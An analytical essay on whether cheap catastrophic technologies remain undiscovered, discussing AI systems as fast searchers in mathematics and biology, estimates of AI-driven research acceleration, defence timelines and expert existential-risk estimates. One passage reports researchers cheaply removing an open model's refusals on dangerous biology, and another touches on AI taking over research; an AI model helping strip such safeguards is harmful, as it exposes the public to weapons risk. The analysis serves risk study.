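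Some of those untested combinations could be made of cheap, familiar parts, but few of them may be any good. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) treats each combination as a recipe whose quality is a matter of luck, and assumes that very good recipes are extremely rare. If quality follows an exponential distribution, for example, the best of a million recipes is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations and 20 allow about a million, so doubling the number of ingredients only about doubles the quality of the best recipe. Progress can therefore be gradual even when the number of possible recipes grows very quickly.

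The same reasoning applies if "quality" means destructive power. People will never run out of combinations to try. But if extremely destructive recipes are as rare as Jones assumes extremely good ones are, someone combining cheap ingredients at random would almost certainly never find one.

### Where nobody has been looking

The fished-out argument assumes that people have already searched the places where dangerous discoveries would be. But they may have exhausted some areas of research without searching others.

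In some areas, useful and dangerous discoveries overlap. Mining companies and armies both want powerful explosives, and a cheap new source of energy would be so valuable that people have searched hard for one. In these areas, ordinary research has probably uncovered many of the easy-to-find hazards as a side effect.

In other fields, past research may have covered little of what could be dangerous. A company wants a product it can control, and it abandons one that keeps harming people, often without finding out how much harm it could do. Some researchers stop as soon as their work looks dangerous, as did several of the biologists who once hoped to make mirror bacteria. Weapons programmes explored some of what was left, but they also wanted products they could control, so an easy but dangerous discovery could remain unmade in a field that looks exhausted.

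A made-up calculation shows how much depends on the overlap between ordinary research and the places where cheap hazards could be. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone expects an average of ten such hazards among the discoveries that present instruments allow, and assumes that they are scattered independently. Suppose also that ordinary research has covered a certain share of those places and found 90 per cent of the easy discoveries there.

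| Share of places covered | Expected hazards found so far | Chance of finding none | Expected hazards remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 7.2 | 0.07 per cent | 2.8 |
| 20 per cent | 1.8 | 17 per cent | 8.2 |
| 5 per cent | 0.45 | 64 per cent | 9.6 |

If research has covered 80 per cent of the places, the lack of any known hazard would be so surprising that the person should doubt the original estimate of ten, and probably conclude that even 2.8 is too high. If it has covered only 5 per cent, the lack of known hazards is about what they would have expected, so they have little reason to change their estimate. Nobody has measured this share. It is probably high for chemical explosives and simple poisons, which people have long studied for destructive uses, and much lower for fields that opened in the past few decades.

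The argument could reasonably justify cutting the expected number of undiscovered cheap hazards several-fold in older fields, but only slightly in newer ones, and not at all in fields that depend on instruments nobody has built yet. It is more useful for predicting who will make a discovery, because an isolated group is unlikely to be first if discoveries keep getting more expensive. For example, developing mirror bacteria at a cost of half a billion dollars would take about 50 times Aum Shinrikyo's weapons budget, though using them might cost far less once a laboratory had made them.

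## AI research systems as searchers

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Mathematicians had been working on it since at least 1939, and a paper from 1884 contains a flawed proof of it. Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, which fitted into a single post. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recalls a remark from 2017 that a smart undergraduate might one day simply write down a counterexample.

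Most of the evidence on past searches comes from human searchers. If AI can quickly find things that experts have missed for decades, the experts' failure to find an easy catastrophic technology is weaker evidence that none exists.

### Overlooked results in mathematics

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It states that if such a function passes a standard test for being reversible near every point, it is reversible everywhere. The counterexample works on lists of three numbers. It passes the test but gives the same output for three different inputs, so it is not reversible.

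Checking the counterexample takes one short calculation and three substitutions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). But in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the function "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". It consists of three polynomials with up to 120 coefficients each, and these 360 coefficients must satisfy 1,329 equations at once. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁷², functions to try.

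The search is tiny given the right idea. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same product. Tao shows that, after a suitable rescaling, this multiplication is reversible near every point. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of it that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Only three kinds of slice need checking, and one works. Mathematicians worked out this explanation after seeing the answer, so it doesn't show how the model found the answer.

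Laplace's rule, applied to the 87 years since 1939, gives a chance of about 1 per cent that a counterexample will appear in the following year. That calculation does not account for AI research systems as a new kind of searcher.

One famous success could be a fluke, and companies choose which successes to announce. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems and put the computing cost at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each result and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

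For a larger release in October, OpenAI disclosed that number: it had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, so the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. If failed attempts used as much as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of computing in total.

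So heavily searched fields still contained results that a new searcher could find with little effort, and at least one of those results was very short. That counts against the argument that people have already made the easy discoveries, because a discovery that is hard for people can be easy for a machine.

The 9 per cent is not an estimate of how many easy catastrophic technologies people have overlooked. Mathematicians had already thought the problems worth stating, whereas nobody has a list of 4,000 candidate catastrophes. A mathematical result also needs no materials, and a computer can often check it, so the objection that a searcher gets no feedback hardly applies in mathematics, though it remains strong for epidemics and social collapse.

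### Proteins and enzymes

Biology is closer to the technologies that cause concern. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). In laboratory tests, the designs showed signs of binding to all five target molecules. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. At that rate, if a laboratory tested 20 designs for a similar target, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that at least one would bind.

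Random proteins bind their targets far less often. In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that about one in 100 billion binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. The targets and tests were different, so the ten-billion-fold gap is only a rough measure of how much understanding can narrow a search. The general-purpose models were also not responsible for the whole improvement, because specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, which also has to reach the right tissue and have the intended effect there without harming the patient.

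A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is harder to interpret. About 950 copies of its model Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 hours of machine work, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years of full-time employment. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

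Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

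Whoever is right, the case is weak evidence that AI searches where people would not, and better evidence that it searches quickly. Either a human team had already made the same discovery independently, or the AI agents had help. The agents were also searching among enzymes that evolution had already produced.

### Slow tests and scarce materials

AI can speed up the thinking in a research project, but faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of reading, design and analysis and 40 weeks of experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 41 weeks instead of 50. A 50-week project that was all thinking would take five. Better designs can save more time by making some experiments unnecessary. If they halve the number of experiments in the first project, it takes 21 weeks.

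*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, predicts this kind of unevenness, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make much of their progress through reasoning and simulation. Drug development and high-energy physics should speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

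Scarce materials limit some technologies more than slow tests do. Someone who got a perfect nuclear bomb design from a model would still need fissile material. But scarcity offers little protection against easy catastrophic technologies, which a small group could make cheaply. Slow tests might still delay the discovery of these technologies.

### Measured and projected acceleration

The best measurement of how much AI speeds up research comes from AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI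 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives that period as March 2024 to October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also had to omit most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

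METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. The argument uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, so some of the acceleration probably comes from those purchases.

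Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour AI must be supplying if it is responsible for the doubling. Labour must have more than doubled, because software is only one source of better models, labour is only one input to better software, and faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. She arrives at very roughly a tenfold increase in labour, close to the 12-fold figure that Anthropic's staff gave informally. She writes that if the increase compounds as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

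In AI research, where experiments run on computers, a tenfold increase in labour may have only doubled the pace of progress. Sciences that have to wait for animals or crops to grow would probably gain less from the same increase. The gain could still be large if labour increased a thousandfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse project increases on that scale. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The number of AI researchers companies could run is growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models rises about 2.5-fold and the amount each model needs falls about tenfold. If AI and human effort were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large by the end. At 4 per cent a year, human effort would take about 65 years to grow as much.

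They expect the trend to slow as companies run short of electricity and chips. They think the computing power and algorithms behind the largest models might together improve ten-million-fold over a decade, or about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year recently. They still conclude that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The resulting dangers they list include biological weapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has yet thought of.

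The projection measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much as the AI systems while working remotely, so it is most convincing for desk work. A century of progress in a decade looks too fast for catastrophic technologies that need long physical experiments, unless robots also multiply the number of laboratories.

### Speed, new places and lower skill

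AI could make undiscovered technologies more dangerous by speeding up discovery, searching in places people would have ignored, or reducing the skill needed to use a discovery. The evidence for each effect is different, and each effect weakens different arguments.

| Effect of AI | Arguments it weakens | Arguments it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| More discoveries per year | Forecasts based on calendar years, and the hope that falling research productivity will delay dangerous discoveries | Limits on the risk per trial or per discovery |
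| Searches in unfamiliar places | The harmless record of invention, the failure of weapons programmes to find anything worse, and the claim that the cheap discoveries have already been made | Limits from physical calculation and from cosmic rays |
| Less skill needed | Reassurance from Aum Shinrikyo's failure and from the Soviet programme's poor results | Any limit on whether a technology is possible |

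There is good evidence that AI increases the number of discoveries per year, at least in mathematics and AI research. A higher rate alone brings the same discoveries sooner. The harm comes from having less time to prepare and from discoveries that people might never have made themselves.

Searching in unfamiliar places is a more serious problem for the statistics, because every bound from experience assumes that future trials resemble past ones. Suppose AI makes 1,000 discoveries, and people would eventually have made 900 of them. The human record is relevant to those 900, but it may set no limit for the other 100. The Jacobian counterexample may have come from such a search, since people missed it for so long, but the CRISPR-like enzymes probably did not. Nobody has measured what share of AI discoveries people would not have made. One way to start would be to count how often human teams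 independently make the same discoveries as AI.

Physical law limits what an AI system can discover, however strange its search. It could not make an antimatter bomb for less than the price of the energy in it, or ignite the air if air always loses energy faster than fusion supplies it. It might find a mistake in how such a limit was calculated, as people sometimes do.

AI could cause harm by reducing the skill needed to use known technologies. An AI adviser that could diagnose each failed attempt might replace some of the unwritten skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a main obstacle to biological weapons. It could not give an untrained person steady hands or a working laboratory, and success in mathematics is no evidence that it could. But even partial help could greatly increase the number of people able to use a technology. If one person in a million is willing to cause a catastrophe,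 a technology that 100 million people can use would be available to about 100 people willing to cause one.

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen doubts this can last, because understanding biology well enough to cure diseases also means understanding how to cause them. He cites a 2023 study in which researchers made an openly available model much more helpful with dangerous biology for a few hundred dollars. He compares building safeguards into models to trying to make matches safe, when people protect themselves from fire mostly by how they build and monitor everything else. The comparison is strongest for models that anyone can download and alter, because a company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and cut off their access.

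### New physics

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) considers what might happen if people have only about 30 years left to steer fundamental physics before AI takes over. Kent takes this seriously as a hypothesis but does not forecast it. Under this hypothesis, the only physics discoveries that could affect human welfare beyond that period are those that change how AI develops.

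A new source of energy is one candidate. Cheap cold fusion, for example, could power data centres but might also make devastating radiation weapons cheap. Kent sees no plausible reason to expect a new energy source. Nothing in subatomic physics since the 1930s suggests a new way of releasing energy, and neither does almost any serious theory about what lies beyond current particle physics. This is further evidence against an undiscovered equivalent of "easy nukes", although it is a physicist's judgement about the direction of research and not a calculated limit.

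Kent thinks a new kind of computing is more plausible. Some theories that go beyond quantum mechanics would allow measurements that reveal more about a system than quantum mechanics permits. He gives a 10 per cent chance that such measurements exist, a 4 per cent chance that they would in principle make computers much more powerful, and a 1 per cent chance of this happening in the medium term. He acknowledges that many readers will find these figures high. A colleague, Renato Renner, has bet him 100 cases of wine to one that physics will not have gone beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040.

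In an extreme version that Kent considers unlikely, finding a solution would be barely harder than checking it. Such a computer could have found the Jacobian counterexample without any clever idea. It would also remove much of the protection provided by the large number of possible designs, but only for hazards that someone can check by calculation. Hazards that appear only in a living animal or a whole society would still need real-world tests.

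Kent would prefer people to make any such discovery while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards. The case for this depends on people using the extra power well. If they used it to build more capable AI sooner, they could lose control of the research even earlier.

### Whether defence can keep up

Nielsen accepts that AI will accelerate protective technologies along with dangerous ones. But he worries that new threats often need a response from the whole of society, which can act only as fast as its institutions, while AI might uncover the threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through a tenfold acceleration to having technology advance at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

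A hypothetical example shows how equal help for both sides can favour the attacker. A weapon takes five years to design and one to make, while the defence takes one year to design and four to test and distribute. If both sides start together, the defence is ready a year before the weapon. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon takes 1.5 years and the defence takes 4.1, so the defence arrives 2.6 years after the weapon.

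Defenders could recover that time by starting earlier, and they have some advantages in doing so. The most capable models belong to large companies, which can use them before releasing them. OpenAI's October results came from a model the public could not use. Anthropic had used another restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in cryptography, which Willison says took $100,000 of computing. When a responsible company finds such a weakness first, it can warn people before anyone exploits it. This works best for software, because copying a fix costs almost nothing, though many users are slow to install it.

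Physical defences take longer, so they help most if they work against threats nobody has identified yet. Nielsen mentions a proposal for wearable devices that would detect new pathogens and help the immune system respond. He also notes that high-containment laboratory space costs about as much per square foot as property in San Francisco, which suggests a frightened rich country could afford to protect many of its buildings. Both ideas are speculative, and neither would protect crops or forests from something like mirror bacteria.

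Companies will pay for some of this protection themselves, because an airline loses customers when its aircraft crash and a chatbot that insults people embarrasses its maker. Nielsen thinks markets are much worse at preventing harm that appears late or affects strangers, such as the harm from asbestos and air pollution. He expects many dangers from advanced AI to be of that kind.

The claim that AI will help defenders is therefore most convincing for software and for precautions that governments take in advance. It is weakest for a technology that one person can use soon after its discovery, because faster research would do little to shorten the wait for a defence. Most of that wait is spent testing the defence, manufacturing it and persuading billions of people to accept it.

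## Expert estimates of risks nobody has identified

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen human-made risk would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a permanent collapse or dystopia.

Ord gave unforeseen risks and engineered pandemics the same odds, 1 in 30. He gave AI that doesn't share human values 1 in 10, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, so unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of it. Spread evenly over the century, 1 in 30 is about 1 in 3,000 per year, roughly 30 times the probable upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived for extinction from all natural causes combined.

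The figure is Ord's personal judgement. One of his reasons is that scientists in 1930, if asked to list the dangers of the next hundred years, would have missed most of those on his list, including nuclear weapons and AI. He has also said he would have given a higher figure if he didn't expect people to put more effort into reducing such risks.

Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts this one between about 1 and 10 per cent. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found that range surprisingly narrow and thought people could reasonably be unsure even of the order of magnitude. Ord's 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, returned to climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not to unforeseen risks. He gave no new numbers and said that none of the old ones had changed much.

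His category only partly overlaps with easy catastrophic technologies. It might leave out a cheap weapon that killed two billion people, because the survivors could recover, and it would include an unforeseen danger that only a superpower could create. The figure also depends on how broad his other categories are. Mirror bacteria, for example, could go under either "engineered pandemics" or "unforeseen".

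Few other people have tried to estimate this. A database of published estimates by Aird (2020) lists one comparable figure, from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The database gives it as 0.5 per cent over a century, but another summary of the report gives 0.1 per cent. Ord's figure is 7 to 33 times as high. Pamlin and Armstrong's category also included some dangers that people had already named but thought unlikely, such as accidents in physics experiments.

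### What surveys leave over

Survey respondents usually estimate the total risk and the risk from named causes. The total minus the sum of the named risks roughly indicates how much risk they attribute to everything else.

People at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford answered one such survey, which Aird describes as informal. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, was much more careful. About half were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and the rest were specialists in the relevant risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally worked in mixed groups.

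The table's medians for the conference come from Aird's database, and those for the superforecasters come from Hadshar and the organisers. In the XPT, extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

| Group and question | Total risk by 2100 | Sum of named causes | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference: extinction | 19 per cent | 17.6 per cent | 1.4 points |
| XPT superforecasters: extinction | 1 per cent | 0.47 per cent | 0.53 points |
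| XPT superforecasters: more than 10 per cent of people die within five years | 9.05 per cent | 7.98 per cent | 1.07 points |

In the last row, which is closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, about an eighth of the total is left over, compared with more than half for extinction.

But the medians for individual dangers need not sum to the median for the total risk, as this subtraction requires. Suppose three forecasters each give a different danger a 3 per cent chance and the other two dangers zero. The median for every danger is then zero, while the median total is 3 per cent. Subtraction would attribute the whole 3 per cent to unlisted dangers, although none of the forecasters believes in any. Some of the named causes also overlap, such as wars and nuclear wars, which the Oxford survey asked about separately. I wouldn't treat any of these remainders as an estimate of unidentified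 risk.

The groups disagreed widely even about the total risk. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The participants had four months and an incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views.

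Individual estimates differ far more than group medians do. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Ord's total is about 16 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Part of the gap exists because Ord also counts permanent collapse and dystopia. The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

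Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks, but being good at guessing what colleagues think is weak evidence that someone can foresee an unknown technology. Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat the specialists only at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

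### Whether the worst dangers are still unrecognised

Ord's estimates are higher for newer risks. He puts the risk from asteroids and comets, which have always threatened the Earth, at 1 in a million, and the risk from nuclear war, which became possible in the twentieth century, at 1 in 1,000. He gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. The most dangerous forms of both depend on technology still under development. If people recognised the most serious known risks most recently, the argument goes, the worst risks may be ones that nobody has recognised yet. The person who proposed this argument gave it at most a 50 per cent chance of being correct.

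An unrecognised danger could already exist. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet, until the early 1980s.

The pattern has more to do with when a danger began than with when people noticed it. The main evidence that an asteroid helped to kill the dinosaurs dates from 1980, 35 years after Hiroshima, yet asteroids are near the bottom of Ord's list because people have survived them for about 2,000 centuries. This suggests a less alarming explanation for the pattern, that new dangers look larger because they have no comparable record of survival to lower the estimate.

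Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to carry a 10 per cent risk per century or a 0.001 per cent risk. Their average estimate is about 5 per cent. If people have already survived the danger for 2,000 centuries, the higher figure is almost impossible and the estimate falls to about 0.001 per cent. For a new technology, the estimate stays at about 5 per cent, which is 5,000 times higher, although both estimates started out the same.

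This explains the pattern without assuming that technology is becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the 5 per cent is too high. If the starting assumption was right, half of such new technologies would carry a 10 per cent risk. If several powerful technologies have arrived without disaster by 2070, people may be able to lower their estimates then, but they don't have that evidence now.

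Closer study has reduced some fears. Ord explains that climate scientists long thought doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. They have since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely. Ord also lowered his estimate of the risk from nuclear war while researching his book. But closer study of mirror bacteria made many scientists more worried.

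Ranking dangers adds another bias, because overestimated dangers tend to rise to the top. Suppose an analyst estimates one danger at 2 per cent when its true risk is 0.25 per cent, and another at 1.1 per cent when its true risk is 1 per cent. The analyst will rank the smaller danger first. In one simulation of an analyst ranking 100 dangers, the median overestimate for the top one was a factor of 60,000. The simulation assumed that most true risks were tiny and that about a third of estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 100. Nobody knows whether either assumption is right, so the factor of 60,000 is not a reliable correction for Ord's list. But the bias still makes the top of such a list a poor place to start an extrapolation.

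### Positions on the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen goes further in *Which Future?*, calling the prospect that superintelligent AI will find cheap recipes for ruin "both distressing and very likely", though he gives no probability.

Sceptics most often argue that science has done far more good than harm, so people should pursue it vigorously and restrict only applications that prove harmful, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. Nielsen held this view for most of his life. He thinks it made sense when even moderate destruction was difficult, but that the past hundred years of science should make people reconsider it.

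Other experts start from history. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued for assuming a low base rate of existential catastrophe unless there is strong evidence that the present is unusual, and Aird records MacAskill's estimate of the total risk this century as 1 per cent. A related objection is that if unforeseen technologies had a 3 per cent chance of ending civilisation, smaller disasters of the same kind should already be common. The usual reply is that these technologies don't exist yet, so they can't have caused smaller disasters.

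Many sceptics doubt that anything could kill everyone. In the XPT, forecasters who thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places and that humans would defend themselves. These are good arguments against extinction, but much weaker arguments against devastation as Bostrom defines it.

Others object to the estimates themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long. But it argues that governments have to set priorities, and points out that they don't worry much about alien invasions. Its objection is stronger for technologies that nobody can describe than for AI, where there are existing systems to study.

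Nielsen also found people who don't want to discuss the question. He thinks they end up accepting the friendly view without having to defend it.

Nielsen attributes much of the disagreement to professional background. Physicists, chemists and biologists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce surprises such as fire and nuclear chain reactions, so they find it easier to believe that nature holds more of them. Economists and security experts have different intuitions. Nielsen has worked in physics, so his explanation also applies to him. He also warns that many of the people most convinced that superintelligence is dangerous got their intuitions from science fiction, where a story only has to be plausible.

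*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, similarly reports that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the risks may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study them. The correlation doesn't show which group has better judgement.

### "Big bang, low bar"

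Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that anyone who wants to dismiss a warning of global catastrophe should need much stronger evidence than the person giving it, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price compares this to a criminal court, where the prosecution faces a higher burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm.

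Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100 per launch. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He expects the same principle to matter for other new technologies.

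Ord's 1 in 30 and even the lower version of Pamlin and Armstrong's figure, 1 in 1,000, are far above Price's figure of 1 in 10 million. On Price's principle, the question deserves attention whichever estimate is more accurate. The comparison is loose because Price's figure is per flight and the estimates are per century, but the estimates are at least 10,000 times higher, which leaves a large margin for error.

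It is harder to say what that attention should lead to. The *Challenger* engineers could recommend waiting for warmer weather because they knew which part might fail. Nobody has that kind of information about an unidentified technology, and Sandberg's objection to banning everything new applies here too. I think Price's principle is a good reason to pay for research into possible hazards and for defences that work against many of them. It is a much weaker reason to stop any particular line of research before anyone has proposed how it could cause harm.

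### Forecasts without feedback

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right more often than others. Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and there are few good short-term proxies. The tournament's results support this warning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-term forecasts but not short-term ones, so checking their short-term forecasts would reveal little about whether their long-term ones were right.

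The problem is even worse for unidentified risks. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1 in 30 per century and another at 1 in 1,000. A century without disaster is about 97 per cent likely under the first estimate and 99.9 per cent likely under the second, so observing one is only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 91 disaster-free centuries to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

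Agreement between experts would be weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, because many of them have read one another's estimates. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose figures are in Aird's database, said of his own numbers, "If you asked me a second time you’ll get all different numbers."

Numerical estimates still have some use because they show whether two people who both call a risk "small" mean 1 in 30 or 1 in a million, and they let others check whether someone's views are consistent. But an estimate of unidentified risk mostly restates the forecaster's prior, so it shouldn't count as evidence in addition to the physical and historical records that shaped that prior. Forecasters could build a relevant track record by predicting something people can check sooner, such as how many new hazards specialists will start taking seriously in the next ten years.
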